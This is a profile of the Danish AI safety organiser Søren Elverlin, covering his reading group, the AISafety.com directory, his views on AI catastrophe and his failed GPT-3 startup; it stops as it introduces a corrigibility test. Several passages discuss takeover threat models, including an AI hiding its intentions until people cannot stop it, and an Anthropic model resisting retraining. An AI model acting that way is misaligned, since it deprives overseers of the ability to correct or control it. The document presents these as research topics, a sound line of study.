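# Søren Elverlin's LessWrong posts and stated views on AI risk and alignment strategy

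## Who is Søren Elverlin, and what has he posted on LessWrong?

Søren Elverlin is a Danish software developer who runs an online reading group on AI safety and leads AISafety.com, a directory for people who want to work in the field. He has posted about both on LessWrong, a forum that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. LessWrong began with essays on human reasoning and has become one of the main places where people argue about the dangers of AI. Elverlin has given his own views on those dangers there in announcements, comments and short posts over roughly a decade. He has also commented on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a related site for discussing how to do the most good.

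A few terms recur in almost everything he writes. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. Building one with goals its makers didn't intend could cause an existential catastrophe, because people may have no chance to correct the mistake. LessWrong users disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is, and many state their own probability, which they call P(doom).

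Elverlin came to AI risk through the Sequences, the long series of essays on reasoning and AI with which Yudkowsky started LessWrong. He read them in 2014 and "set out to verify whether AI risk was real", according to *About us*, the AISafety.com team's description of itself. In 2016 he founded a Danish association, AI Safety Danmark, and the next year he bought the AISafety.com domain, all alongside a job in software. He began preparing to leave that job in early 2021 and went on to start a company that did not last, as he recalled in *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* (2023). He also wrote there that he had not felt competent to do technical alignment research himself and had aimed instead at "capacity-building". That describes most of his public work before and since, which has mainly been building things that help other people learn about AI risk or find a way to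 work on it.

### The reading group

The reading group is the oldest of these projects still running. In January 2017, Elverlin invited LessWrong users to its meetings, which were then weekly. The group was due to discuss "How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?" by the researcher Kaj Sotala on 1 February. Elverlin promised to publish slides beforehand and present the article himself, so people could attend without having read it.

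The format has barely changed. Sessions open with small talk and introductions, and then the host summarises the week's text. The group discusses the text, moves on to AI safety more generally, and finally chooses the next reading. An older description on the EA Forum, *AISafety.com Reading Group*, lists the summary as taking about 20 minutes; by 2025 Elverlin was allowing half an hour. The group puts the summary on YouTube so people who miss a meeting can watch it.

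The practical arrangements have changed more. For years the group met on Skype, and newcomers joined by adding Elverlin as a contact. By 2025 it was meeting in EA Gathertown, a virtual space where participants move figures around a map and talk to whoever is nearby, and members did most of their organising on Discord. The meetings had also moved from Wednesday to Thursday. In 2021 Elverlin told a LessWrong user that the group still met, but only every second week; by 2025 it was weekly again. Only the starting time seems to have stayed the same, probably at 20:45 Danish time. Elverlin gave it as 19:45 UTC in the winter of 2017, as 18:45 UTC in a later notice, which would match Danish summer time, and as 20:45 Central European Time in 2025.

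Some authors have come to discuss their own work. In one announcement, Elverlin invited people to hear Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, present a research agenda on how an AI might work out a person's preferences. The earlier guests he listed presented both the case for alarm about AI and serious objections to it. Paul Christiano, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Rohin Shah are alignment researchers with quite different approaches. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control a superintelligence. Matthijs Maas works on AI governance, and Robin Hanson is an economist who has argued against Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden takeover by a single system.

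The visit by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, is the best documented on LessWrong. Drexler had proposed that advanced AI might develop as a large collection of specialised services, with no single agent pursuing its own goals. Elverlin gathered most of the questions in a slide deck before the session, and the group ran out of time before reaching the last few. Drexler asked him not to upload a recording. Elverlin instead offered to try to recall the answers to any questions LessWrong users picked from the deck. One user was interested in "pretty much all of the questions", and the thread also includes another participant's notes on several of them. That participant thought Drexler and Elverlin had partly misunderstood each other on whether AI tools tend to turn into agents.

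By the fall of 2025 the group had reached its 327th session, on Nina Panickssery's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Session 328 covered the book's fourth chapter and a long critique by Petr Kašpárek. An early version of the announcement, *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, made the critique the topic. A later version changed the topic to a point-by-point discussion of the chapter, opening with a joint presentation by Elverlin and Kašpárek. Elverlin wrote that they had put "quite a bit of effort into trying to understand each other", though they still disagreed about the conclusion. Preparing a talk with a critic takes much more work than inviting one to speak, which suggests that Elverlin likes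 to work through disagreements with his critics.

### AISafety.com

*AISafety.com* (Elverlin, 2024), posted on LessWrong on 17 May 2024, announced the site of that name as a "list-of-lists" of courses, communities, projects, jobs, events, funders and organisations. Elverlin had owned the domain for about seven years when the site took on this role. The site was a response to people who wanted to help with AI safety but often reported that they could not find the right resources among the many that already existed. The job listings came from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and several of the lists came from Alignment Ecosystem Development, a mostly volunteer effort that builds online tools for the field.

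The team built the site cheaply, with Elverlin's own money, and said it did not accept donations. The EA Forum version of the launch post, also titled *AISafety.com*, lists Elverlin as "project owner and funder", Melissa Samworth as designer, Bryce Robertson as the person checking quality and resources, a back-end developer, and 18 volunteers. The team asked readers to estimate the percentage chance that they would use the site within a year ("Please be brutally honest"). One LessWrong reader thought they were unlikely to use it themselves because they had already come across most of the resources, but put the chance of sending it to someone else at 90%. That is a reasonable result for a site meant for newcomers, though it is one person's forecast.

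The site has since moved from one man's savings to grants. Alignment Ecosystem Development sought donations for design, content and development through an online appeal, *AISafety.com Fundraiser*, but apparently raised nothing. Its main funding has come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that recommends how wealthy donors should spend on humanity's long-term survival. The fund recommended $91,000 for Alignment Ecosystem Development in its 2025 round. In 2026 it recommended $150,000 under the name AISafety.com, with $29,000 to come from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $121,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. (The fund's separate grants to "AISafety Info" go to a different project with a similar name.) In *About us* the team puts its annual funding at about $100,000, which covers one full-time salary, one part-time salary and costs such as hosting.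 Everyone else volunteers. The 2026 recommendation would therefore allow some growth, though the operation is still very small.

Most of Elverlin's later posts about the directory announce new pages, usually with Robertson as first author. *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc* (Robertson and Elverlin, 4 March 2025) introduced a page of recommended media that readers can filter by format, such as newsletters, books or YouTube channels. Robertson and Elverlin intended it for people trying to keep up with fast-moving news and for organisers who wanted a single link to give beginners. A commenter suggested more sources, and Robertson added some of them.

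The team later redesigned the whole site. In *New homepage for AI safety resources* it conceded that the old version "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user". Interviews with regular users had shown that many knew only one or two of the ten resource pages, and often found the others useful once someone pointed them out. The new homepage is meant to direct each visitor to the relevant page, and the team was considering a chatbot to do the same. A commenter from AI Safety Quest, whose volunteers advise newcomers in individual calls, wrote that they shared the site more than any other resource, and thought a guided tour of it could make up about a third of their calls. This comment is the best public evidence that people use the directory as Elverlin intended, though it comes from an organisation close to the project.

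By February 2026, visitors to the homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, could also book free calls with advisors, look for volunteer projects and read a guide to donating. The featured funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also pays for the site.

An eleventh page, for people who want to start an organisation, followed on 19 April 2026. On the EA Forum, *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues, 2026) listed incubators, venture capital firms, articles, tools and fiscal sponsors, which are established charities that handle money and legal duties for new projects. The idea came largely from Ryan Kidd, who kept sending the same links to would-be founders. Unusually for these announcements, the post opens with a claim about strategy, that AI safety is "at least partly bottlenecked by a lack of orgs". Elverlin's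 support for this claim is of some interest because he had by then seen a young organisation fail from the inside, although he shares the claim with three co-authors.

### Conferences in Denmark

On 23 November 2018, AI Safety Danmark co-hosted *Ansvarlige algoritmer* ("Responsible Algorithms"), a conference at Christiansborg, the seat of the Danish parliament. The other hosts were parliament's education and research committee, the Danish society of engineers, and the SIRI Commission, a group studying the effects of AI on society. The government was preparing a national AI strategy, and the hosts asked what Denmark wanted from AI and what demands to place on it.

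The gatherings Elverlin has advertised on LessWrong since 2025 focus on existential risk. The first, *Copenhagen ACX-Risk from AI* (2025), took place on 25 October 2025 in Brøndby, a suburb of Copenhagen. The city's ACX group, made up of readers of Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten*, organised it, and the programme included a half-hour presentation of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event was also Copenhagen's meetup in a worldwide series for the blog's readers, and the notice for that series, *Copenhagen ACX Meetups Everywhere Fall 2025* (2025), invited people to come even if they wanted to talk about something else. A second conference of the same name was set for 28 February 2026 at the same address, and on 1 March the organisers posted a notice for another, *Copenhagen ACX-Risk from AI* (2026).

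The Danish AI Safety Conference, planned for a Saturday in late August 2026, was more ambitious. Its organisers described it as the first national conference in Denmark on catastrophic and existential risks from AI, and as a successor to "three smaller community-scale gatherings", presumably the Copenhagen ones. They wanted it to become a regular event. The programme was to run from ten in the morning into the evening, with technical talks before lunch and governance and policy after it. Two speakers had confirmed. Lukas Galke Poech, of the University of Southern Denmark, was to talk about mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal parts to work out how it computes its answers. Rasmus Herlo, of the University of Copenhagen, was to give the keynote. Admission was free for up to 60 people, and the registration page showed 17 sign-ups in June 2026. No account of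 the day has come to light, so the attendance and final list of speakers are unknown.

### How much his posts reveal about his views

These announcements show how Elverlin spends his time more clearly than they show what he believes. The reading group's members choose their texts together, and often pick ones that some of them think are wrong. The posts about the directory usually have several authors and seldom take a position on anything contested.

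Elverlin states his opinions mainly in replies to other people and in quick takes, the short posts that LessWrong users keep on a running page of their own. In a reply he is usually answering one claim, on someone else's terms, so a remark that sounds sweeping may have been meant narrowly. Older comments may also not reflect his current views. The earliest were written before any AI system could hold a sensible conversation, and he has since publicly dropped at least one theory about the limits of language models.

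His one long piece is the 2023 retrospective on his startup, which deals with a single project. He does not appear to have written an essay that sets out his whole position, so readers have to piece together how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, and what he thinks people should do about it, from remarks in separate threads, often years apart.

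## How likely and how bad does he think an AI catastrophe would be?

Elverlin expects advanced AI to turn out either very well or very badly, with almost nothing in between. He explained this most fully in reply to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an EA Forum post whose author wanted to know what people mean by "doom". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The author listed eleven outcomes, roughly from worst to best, and asked readers for the mildest one they would still call doom:

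1. A catastrophe of mass suffering.
2. Human extinction.
3. AGI keeps about a thousand people alive in a space station forever.
4. AGI overheats the Earth as it expands into space, but saves about a thousand people in a bunker, and humans eventually repopulate the planet.
5. AGI freezes people while the Earth overheats and revives them once it recovers.
6. AGI kills perhaps a tenth of humanity and takes control.
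7. AGI kills perhaps a tenth of humanity and does not take control.
8. AGI takes control without bloodshed and runs a surveillance state that stops people from building a rival or settling space, though human welfare rises quickly.
9. AGI does the same with a light touch.
10. Nobody ends up worse off, some people become very rich, and humans control any expansion into space.
11. Everyone's welfare rises dramatically, inequality grows, and humans keep that control.

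In an earlier survey of AI experts, the poll's author noticed that some people put nearly all their probability on extinction or bliss. The author called this pattern a "MIRI torch" because on a chart it looks like a dark handle with only bright colour above it. Elverlin replied that his own distribution had this shape. He thought scenarios 3 to 9 were "not in a stable equilibrium", because people who are "powerless, worthless and an obstacle to those in power" will "just end up dead".

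### His overall probability

The torch shape doesn't show how much of the probability falls on extinction, and Elverlin does not appear to have published an overall P(doom). But under the heading "We should slow AI down", he wrote, "Otherwise I expect AI will kill us", which presumably means he thinks extinction is more likely than not if nobody slows AI down. He has also estimated that a five-year delay would cut existential risk by about ten percentage points, so his estimate of the total risk must be at least that high.

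Another user supposed that AI carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that 70 years of caution would lower it to 5%. Elverlin asked for a link to anyone who believed something like this and suspected that the assumptions were "extremely niche". He didn't say which number he found odd, but he estimates that a five-year delay would remove twice as much risk as that user's 70-year delay. He also mentions a 50% estimate in his comments, which came from an Anthropic developer he met at a party.

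### Could people survive without power?

Elverlin's reason for dismissing the middle scenarios fits scenario 7 less well than some of the others, because the AGI never takes control there and the survivors aren't powerless. A comment under the poll, apparently by the poll's author, describes how something like this could happen. Developers usually replace a model fairly soon, so a model with its own goals might attempt a takeover even if it would probably fail, and a failed attempt could warn people to be more careful.

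In scenarios 8 and 9 people lose control of the future but go on living, perhaps comfortably. This is usually called disempowerment, and it could also happen gradually, as people hand over more decisions to AI. The main argument that people might survive it is that an AGI would lose very little by sparing them. The same commenter estimated that sparing the Earth would delay an AGI's expansion into space by around a month, reducing what it stood to gain by about one part in a trillion. An AGI that cared about people even very slightly might therefore leave them alone.

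The poll's author replied to Elverlin by citing Paul Christiano, who expects most people to survive an AI takeover because AI would have a minute amount of something like kindness. The author conceded that humans wiped out their closest competitors, but noted that they tolerate many other species that get slightly in their way. The author also believed that Yudkowsky and Soares see a decent chance of one or more of scenarios 3 to 5, but couldn't find where they had written this. The supposed reason is that an AI could keep some humans alive with little effort, and doing so would show other superintelligences that it cooperates. If the author is right about their views, MIRI's two best-known figures don't quite hold the position associated with MIRI.

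I̶n̶ this exchange the poll's author has the better of the argument about stability.

Elverlin's claim depends on an AI that gives human survival no weight at all, because even a tiny weight would be enough for it to spare humans if they were only a trivial obstacle. He doesn't explain why the weight should be zero, and he does not appear to have answered the commenter's objection. The commenter accepted that an AGI in a great hurry, or at war with other AIs, might not spare anyone even if doing so took little effort. A gradual loss of control could also end in extinction later, and the poll's author asked people to count that case as extinction.

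The poll drew only 21 answers on the definition of doom, and about 80% of them did not count disempowerment as doom. The definition can greatly change a person's estimate, as it does for the commenter who gave disempowerment 60% and mass loss of life 15%. It hardly changes Elverlin's, which may be why he called the question confused.

He has been much more confident that people would survive disasters caused by humans. In January 2017, a sceptic commenting on his LessWrong invitation to the reading group asked what evil an AGI could do that a capable enough group of humans could not. The sceptic's example was Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who conceived of the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon meant to spread long-lasting radiation. The sceptic argued that Szilard could probably have wiped out humanity, and that nobody credits our survival to research on "Friendly" Hungarians.

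The replies defending AI safety are probably Elverlin's, since he had posted the invitation. He accepted that long-term AI safety would probably be a bad priority if many people could already kill everyone, but he strongly denied that they could. He gave Szilard less than one chance in a thousand of killing everyone, even if Szilard had wanted to. He guessed that the most plausible candidates in 2017 were Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin, and he was 99.99% sure that they would leave survivors.

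The sceptic answered that no existing AGI could do as much damage as either man, and that the number of people able to do tremendous harm was likely to grow. The first point is weak, because Elverlin was worried about future systems. The second is better, because Elverlin had made the case for AI safety depend on a fact that technology could change. He arguably conceded too much, because if many people could kill everyone, that would be a reason to work on both dangers.

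### Expected deaths

The poll's author also asked how high P(doom) must be before developing AGI becomes unacceptable, and suggested weighing benefits such as longer lives and an end to factory farming. Elverlin thought most of this was irrelevant. He viewed the question as morally the same as asking what share of the world's population you are willing to kill in expectation.

Expected deaths are the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If doom kills all 8.2 billion people alive, a million expected deaths corresponds to a risk of about 0.012%, and a billion to about 12%. Elverlin called both answers "monstrous", but the median poll respondent drew the line between them, at 1%, or 82 million expected deaths. Only a handful of people answered that question. Elverlin limited his claim to "non-extreme values" but didn't say which values he considered extreme.

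The calculation equates doom with killing, which works only because Elverlin expects powerless people to die. Someone who counts a gentle AI takeover as doom can accept a 10% risk of it without accepting any deaths.

The poll's author replied that delay also leads to deaths, because billions of people will die over the coming decades without AGI. AGI might save many of them just by ending poverty, and it might also prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a 1% risk of extinction would mean as many expected deaths as waiting about 16 months. Someone who thinks delay adds little safety could reasonably conclude that waiting would lead to more deaths. On Elverlin's estimate of what delay achieves, waiting would still save more lives, because cutting the risk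 by ten percentage points saves 820 million expected lives, while some 300 million people die in five years.

Elverlin's case doesn't depend on that comparison, because he had already written that no such benefit makes the gamble moral and that nobody may "unilaterally decide to roll the dice on omnicide" (the killing of everyone). This is a rule about what people may do to others, so the lives AGI might save don't justify breaking it. The poll's author asked whether the real objection was to the word "unilaterally", and whether the United Nations could acceptably vote for AGI at a 33% chance of doom, a level that one paper had said economic growth could justify. Elverlin does not appear to have replied. A vote would address a complaint about consent, but it would still leave 2.7 billion expected deaths, and he had called a far smaller number monstrous.

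If we applied the expected-deaths test literally, we would also have to condemn things most of us accept. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, yet few of us think it monstrous to allow cars. AI seems different mainly because it could kill everyone at once, leaving nobody to recover, and because a few companies would be taking the risk for the rest of the world. Elverlin's remark about omnicide expresses this difference better than his arithmetic does.

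### Would a capable AI see that its goals were pointless?

Elverlin has argued against the idea that an AI clever enough to defeat humanity would also be clever enough to drop a stupid goal. He did so at a reading-group session on AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, an interview from August 2019, and described the session in a LessWrong quick take. Davis is a computer scientist at New York University who works on representing commonsense knowledge in programs. The interview was part of a project documenting the arguments of people who are relatively optimistic about advanced AI (Long 2019, *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks*).

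Elverlin told the group that it was fundamentally mistaken to say that an AI with common sense "will realize that there's no point in turning the world into paperclips". He said the line sounded like an argument from someone who had not read *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a thought experiment Bostrom used in the book, an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into them.

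He later called this his "most strident and impolite presentation yet", and admitted that the remark was ad hominem and that this pained him. He still felt that someone should say the emperor had no clothes. One commenter sympathised, writing that a solid argument sometimes can't be put together in five minutes.

The remark was also unfair to Davis, who knew the argument and had rejected it. Davis (2014) reviewed the book in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* and disputed Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is especially hard to build into a machine. MIRI replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis had credited Bostrom with stronger claims than Bostrom made, such as that intelligence could be infinite.

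Elverlin's underlying objection is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A paperclip-making AI could understand that people find its goal absurd, and even predict what they would say about it, but this would give it no reason to stop unless it already cared what people thought. Elverlin has also used the thesis, together with what he called a "lack of moral realism", against one point in a scenario about AI on the EA Forum. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Rejecting it rules out the hope that a superintelligence will discover the moral truth and follow it. The orthogonality thesis doesn't require rejecting moral realism, though, since a mind could know the moral truth and ignore it.

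This answers the line about paperclips well but Davis's review less well, because the thesis is only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Davis could accept that and still think engineers will find it fairly easy to build in good goals, perhaps with help from the AI's own common sense.

Elverlin tends to judge critics by whether they have addressed the standard arguments. He asked whether another long post contained any response to *Superintelligence* or to Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities", which gives reasons to expect alignment to fail. He can be very patient with critics who do engage with these arguments. The group spent two sessions on a critique by the EA Forum user Fods12, and Elverlin recorded a paragraph-by-paragraph answer.

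He also asked Eric Drexler whether AI would have goals of its own. His question drew on an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argues that AI tools will tend to become agents, largely because systems that act are more useful than systems that only advise. According to another participant's notes, Elverlin treated the distinction between tools and agents as the same as that between distributed and centralised processing. Drexler disagreed and discussed only the latter distinction. He thought it mattered little, since even a single neural network uses different processes for different tasks, each of which can count as a separate service.

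### Chapter 4 and its critics

If an AI's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, its training has to. Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For", discusses how training shapes those goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured creatures that passed on their genes, but it produced people who like sweet food and sex for their own sake, and who invented calorie-free sweeteners and birth control once they could. Developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it so that it scores better on their tasks. The AI may likewise come to want things that went along with high scores, and pursue them in ways nobody intended once it has more options. The book's *Resources for Chapter 4* lists the question of why training wouldn't simply remove such goals.

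In session 327, Elverlin's group discussed Nina Panickssery's critique in *Book Review* (2025). She shares the worry that superintelligence carries a significant risk. Her main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares show that something could happen and then write as if it will. She accepts that evolution and training are both searches, the first over distributions of genes and the second over the numbers in a network. But she thinks their book applies the comparison at the wrong level, because selection acts on genes and they ask what whole humans want.

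Her argument doesn't depend much on this point, because she agrees that training can produce systems with goals other than the one they were trained on. For example, a network trained to predict text can work towards finishing a piece of software. She focuses on how consistent and lasting such goals are, and a language model tries to write a poem only when someone asks for one. People also choose the data and tasks that shape an AI, so she expects any single overriding goal to look more like "follow the human's instruction" than like something alien.

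Panickssery also disputes one of the book's main pieces of evidence, an experiment in which an Anthropic model resisted retraining. The researchers had first trained the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and it then resisted training that would have made it harmful. To her, the model seems to have kept the goals its makers gave it. That is a fair point about where the goals came from, but if the first round of training had gone wrong, the same resistance would have made the mistake harder to correct.

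Others have criticized the analogy itself. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that broad comparisons of this kind may have been reasonable in 2005, but that direct evidence about how trained AIs behave now outweighs them. Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding, because developers can deliberately select for friendliness, which evolution never did. These objections are strong reasons not to treat the chapter as proof, but they give less reason for confidence about superintelligence, because the direct evidence comes from systems that people could still correct.

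In a comment on Panickssery's review, someone who was probably Elverlin wrote that the reading group thought the review was "one of the best object-level responses" to the book. The commenter had recorded a response and asked for her thoughts on it, so they evidently had objections too.

The joint session with Petr Kašpárek, whose critique Elverlin called "substantial" in *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, was also about this chapter. The announcement doesn't give either man's arguments, but Elverlin's other comments suggest he was defending the chapter's conclusion.

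## What did his failed alignment startup teach him?

The startup was Elverlin's main attempt at doing his own alignment research, and it closed after 18 months. In his *Retrospective*, posted in May 2023, he blames rapid progress in language models and the ordinary difficulties of starting a company.

He prepared to leave his software job in early 2021 because he had started to take shorter timelines to AGI seriously. Giving up his salary is the best evidence of how seriously he took them. He doesn't explain what changed his mind or how short he thought timelines were, and he does not appear to have published a dated forecast, then or since.

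### Cotra's proposal

The idea for the company came from the reading group, which had studied an essay by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted alignment researchers to work on "narrowly superhuman" models, which are, or could become, better than people at a particular task.

Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had learned from a lot of medical writing and could perhaps have given better advice than strangers on Reddit. But its training had taught it to continue text, so someone who described their symptoms was likely to get an imitation of a random internet user. She wanted researchers to close the gap between what a model can do and what people can get it to do.

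This is hard when the people training a model know less than it does, because they can't easily tell its best answer from one that just sounds good. Cotra suggested practising on tasks where somebody can check. Researchers would choose a task that the model does better than one group of people but worse than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group train the model as well as the experts would. For example, people who speak English but hardly any French might try to train a translation model, and bilingual speakers could judge the result. She called this "sandwiching". People may eventually need to supervise AI that is more capable than all of them, and she thought researchers should run into the problems while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe.

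Cotra also wanted the work to make models useful on complicated real-world tasks. Elverlin found this argument compelling, so he set the project up as a startup. His co-workers were Volkan Erdogan, Timothy Aris and Robert Miles, best known for his YouTube videos on AI safety. They planned to automate some of a company's business processes with GPT-3, and in exchange the company would give them data for alignment research.

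Elverlin's company needed two conflicting kinds of task. Customers would pay for processes that GPT-3 handled well, but the team learned most from those it handled badly. Cotra's essay helps to explain this tension. She expected readers to object that her proposal sounded like ordinary profit-seeking, and replied that a business looks for the easiest task it can sell, while a researcher should pick tasks that are difficult in an interesting way.

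### Money and the first contract

In November 2021, Elverlin estimated a 20% chance of success, and his colleagues agreed. He invested DKK 420,000 of his own money (about $55,000 by his conversion), drew no salary and paid the others modestly. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants to projects meant to reduce existential risk, contributed $50,000. The grant application gave a 60% probability of failure, which implies at most a 40% chance of success. Elverlin doesn't comment on the two estimates or say whether they used the same definition of success.

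His confidence grew in the spring of 2022, when a personal contact helped him win a preliminary project with a large company that wanted to stay anonymous. The project paid $1,300 a month, too little to support a team of four. Elverlin built a Microsoft Outlook add-in to check Word documents that were almost in a standard format. The work took longer than he expected because some requirements emerged late, but the client ended up very satisfied.

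In hindsight, this was weak evidence that the startup would succeed. The project apparently used a language model only to generate code, so it didn't produce the data the team wanted. It also didn't test whether customers with no personal connection to the company would buy the full product.

The team soon shrank. Having a customer so early made Miles's role redundant, and he left on good terms. Half a year later Aris received a PhD offer, which left Elverlin and Erdogan with a little help from two others. Startup guides generally advise against founding a company alone. Elverlin later thought he should have seen a warning sign earlier, because even with four people he was doing a disproportionate share of the work.

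### Why the business failed

The full project was much more ambitious. Several GPT-3 models, each fine-tuned for a different stage of the work, would answer incoming emails and carry out whatever process each email called for. The team would put as much context as possible into each prompt. They started with a shared mailbox, where the system had to sort messages and pass tasks to the right members of a department. Early experiments suggested this was feasible.

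The surrounding software caused more trouble. The team had overestimated their knowledge of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to a user's account in another. Elverlin tried hiring consultants through the freelancing site Upwork, with mixed results, and finding them took a surprising amount of time. A commenter who had run into similar problems thought they were very common.

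Office politics did more damage. The client's own business automation department tried to place itself between Elverlin's software and the people who would use it. He objected but lost, and soon discovered that the department had started a competing project. The intended users were enthusiastic when the team presented its system. But the startup's champion in procurement said he didn't have time to decide and stalled for a month, and Elverlin correctly concluded that the client would choose its own project. He wrote that finding customers was probably his weak point.

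Meanwhile, Microsoft was preparing to build language models into Office. Elverlin expected to offer more customisation than Microsoft, but doubted that he could make a profit competing with it. A different client might have signed, but this commercial problem was more basic because that client would probably have used Office too.

One commenter suggested that he could have done the work by hand first. Startup founders call this a "Wizard of Oz" test: a hidden person does the work that customers believe a machine is doing. Customers only want their problem solved, so the team could have found out whether anyone would pay before they had working software. Elverlin replied that this might have been feasible, although speed was a large part of what he was selling. He said he could have told the client to expect slower service for the first couple of months, in which case "we plausibly could have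 failed faster, which is highly desirable".

The suggestion was probably even better than either of them noted. Doing the work by hand would have given the team a record of how a person handled each email, which they needed as a standard for judging where GPT-3 went wrong. If the client had let them read its mail, they could have gathered research data before solving the problems with OAuth and Azure.

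### His aversion to advancing AI

Elverlin had a "strong deontological aversion to increasing AI capabilities", meaning that he thought it wrong to help make AI more powerful, whatever the benefits. He therefore kept the startup as quiet as he could without making people curious about what he was hiding. He wrote that this significantly complicated both raising money and finding customers. Staying quiet also made it hard to think big and raise a lot of money, which another commenter thought a successful startup needs to do because venture capitalists see small efforts as inefficient.

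The worry behind the secrecy was reasonable. A startup that made money from GPT-3 could have encouraged others to invest in larger models, even if it never trained one. Cotra had discussed this danger in her essay, estimating that AI as a whole received about a hundred times as much money as the kind of research she was proposing. Each dollar spent on that research would therefore have to attract around $100 of new investment to speed up AI as a whole by the same proportion. She thought this unlikely, though she conceded that exciting demonstrations attract investors more than written arguments do.

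Her estimate wouldn't have satisfied someone who follows a rule whatever the consequences. But secrecy isn't an obvious way to follow such a rule either, because if selling automation built on GPT-3 counts as advancing AI, keeping it secret doesn't change that. Secrecy makes sense mainly as a way to limit the consequences, which were likely to be small because OpenAI was already selling access to the same model. Elverlin sacrificed a lot for a precaution that probably made little difference to the pace of AI. He doesn't say whether he would make the same choice again.

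### A theory about strategic reasoning

The research failed for a separate reason. A commenter asked why business data would help with alignment. Elverlin explained that when the company started, he had suspected that some of GPT-3's failures were symptoms of a general inability of language models to reason strategically.

He gives an example of the kind of failure that interested him. A customer asks whether a product can arrive before a certain date. The employee handling the request works out that the product would just miss the date under normal procedure, but also sees that the order could be very profitable. A sensible employee would depart from the procedure to win the order. The team could not get GPT-3 to do this.

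At least three explanations were possible. Language models in general might be unable to weigh a procedure against the purpose it serves. GPT-3 might have been too weak. Or it might have had the ability, as in Cotra's health example, but the team hadn't found a prompt that brought it out. Elverlin's theory was the first. By automating processes that seemed to need strategic thinking, along with similar but simpler ones, he hoped to map where the limitation began.

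To take over from people against their will, an AI would probably have to plan many steps ahead, predict how they would respond, and hide its intentions until they could no longer stop it. If language models could never do this, companies could keep making them larger with much less danger, and the serious risk would come later, from some other kind of AI. If GPT-3 was just too weak, a later language model might be able to do it without any new idea, and there could be little warning.

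OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. After his team experimented with it, Elverlin wrote in the post that GPT-3's failures at strategic reasoning "probably" came from its limited capabilities, and in the comments he called his theory "now falsified". "Falsified" is fair if GPT-4 succeeded where GPT-3 had failed, because one capable language model would refute a claim about all of them. But he didn't publish the experiments, and he described the tasks as only "kinda strategic if you squint". The experiments removed his evidence that language models can't reason strategically, but they didn't establish how well such models can plan over months or against an opponent.

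The result also removed a reason to expect dangerous AI to be far off. Elverlin doesn't say how much it changed his timelines.

Researchers now test long-range planning directly, with mixed results. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 leading models each run the buying desk of a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days. Some customers who received short deliveries ordered less in the following weeks, so a bad decision could take a long time to show up in the accounts. Only three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. The models often identified a problem without acting on it. In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. Grok 4.7 linked falling orders to its own short deliveries in 26 runs, but it did not protect all its customers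 within three days in any of them.

This result is rather like Elverlin's late-delivery example, and concluding from it that language models can't plan would repeat his mistake. In *StoreBench* (2026), four models that ran a simulated shop for a full year scored between 0.966 and 0.976, near the top of the scale and well above the 0.764 of a reference strategy. That year contained no scripted shock, which may have made it easier. Together, the two results suggest that planning ability varies a good deal with the task and the setup, and they give little support to the kind of fixed limit Elverlin had in mind.

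By mid-April 2023 the client was not going to commit, Microsoft looked too strong and the research data was unpromising, so Elverlin closed the business. The unpromising data would have been enough to end the project as he had conceived it, even with a willing client. Another commenter asked whether the project had resembled the work of ARC Evals, a team that ran evaluations (tests of what AI models can do and tend to do). Elverlin said that some kind of evaluation had been one possible use of the work. He added that real business data was much messier than ARC's carefully constructed tests, and that this had advantages and disadvantages.

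Elverlin thought each external obstacle had been hard to predict, but he could have foreseen that there would be some. He also believed he had improved his skills considerably. He wrote that the company was likely to change direction, and a year later its web address became that of the AISafety.com directory.

### Testing a prompt for corrigibility

Elverlin also used GPT-4 for a small test of one of Yudkowsky's ideas about corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. He described the test in a quick take on the day the reading group was due to discuss the topic.

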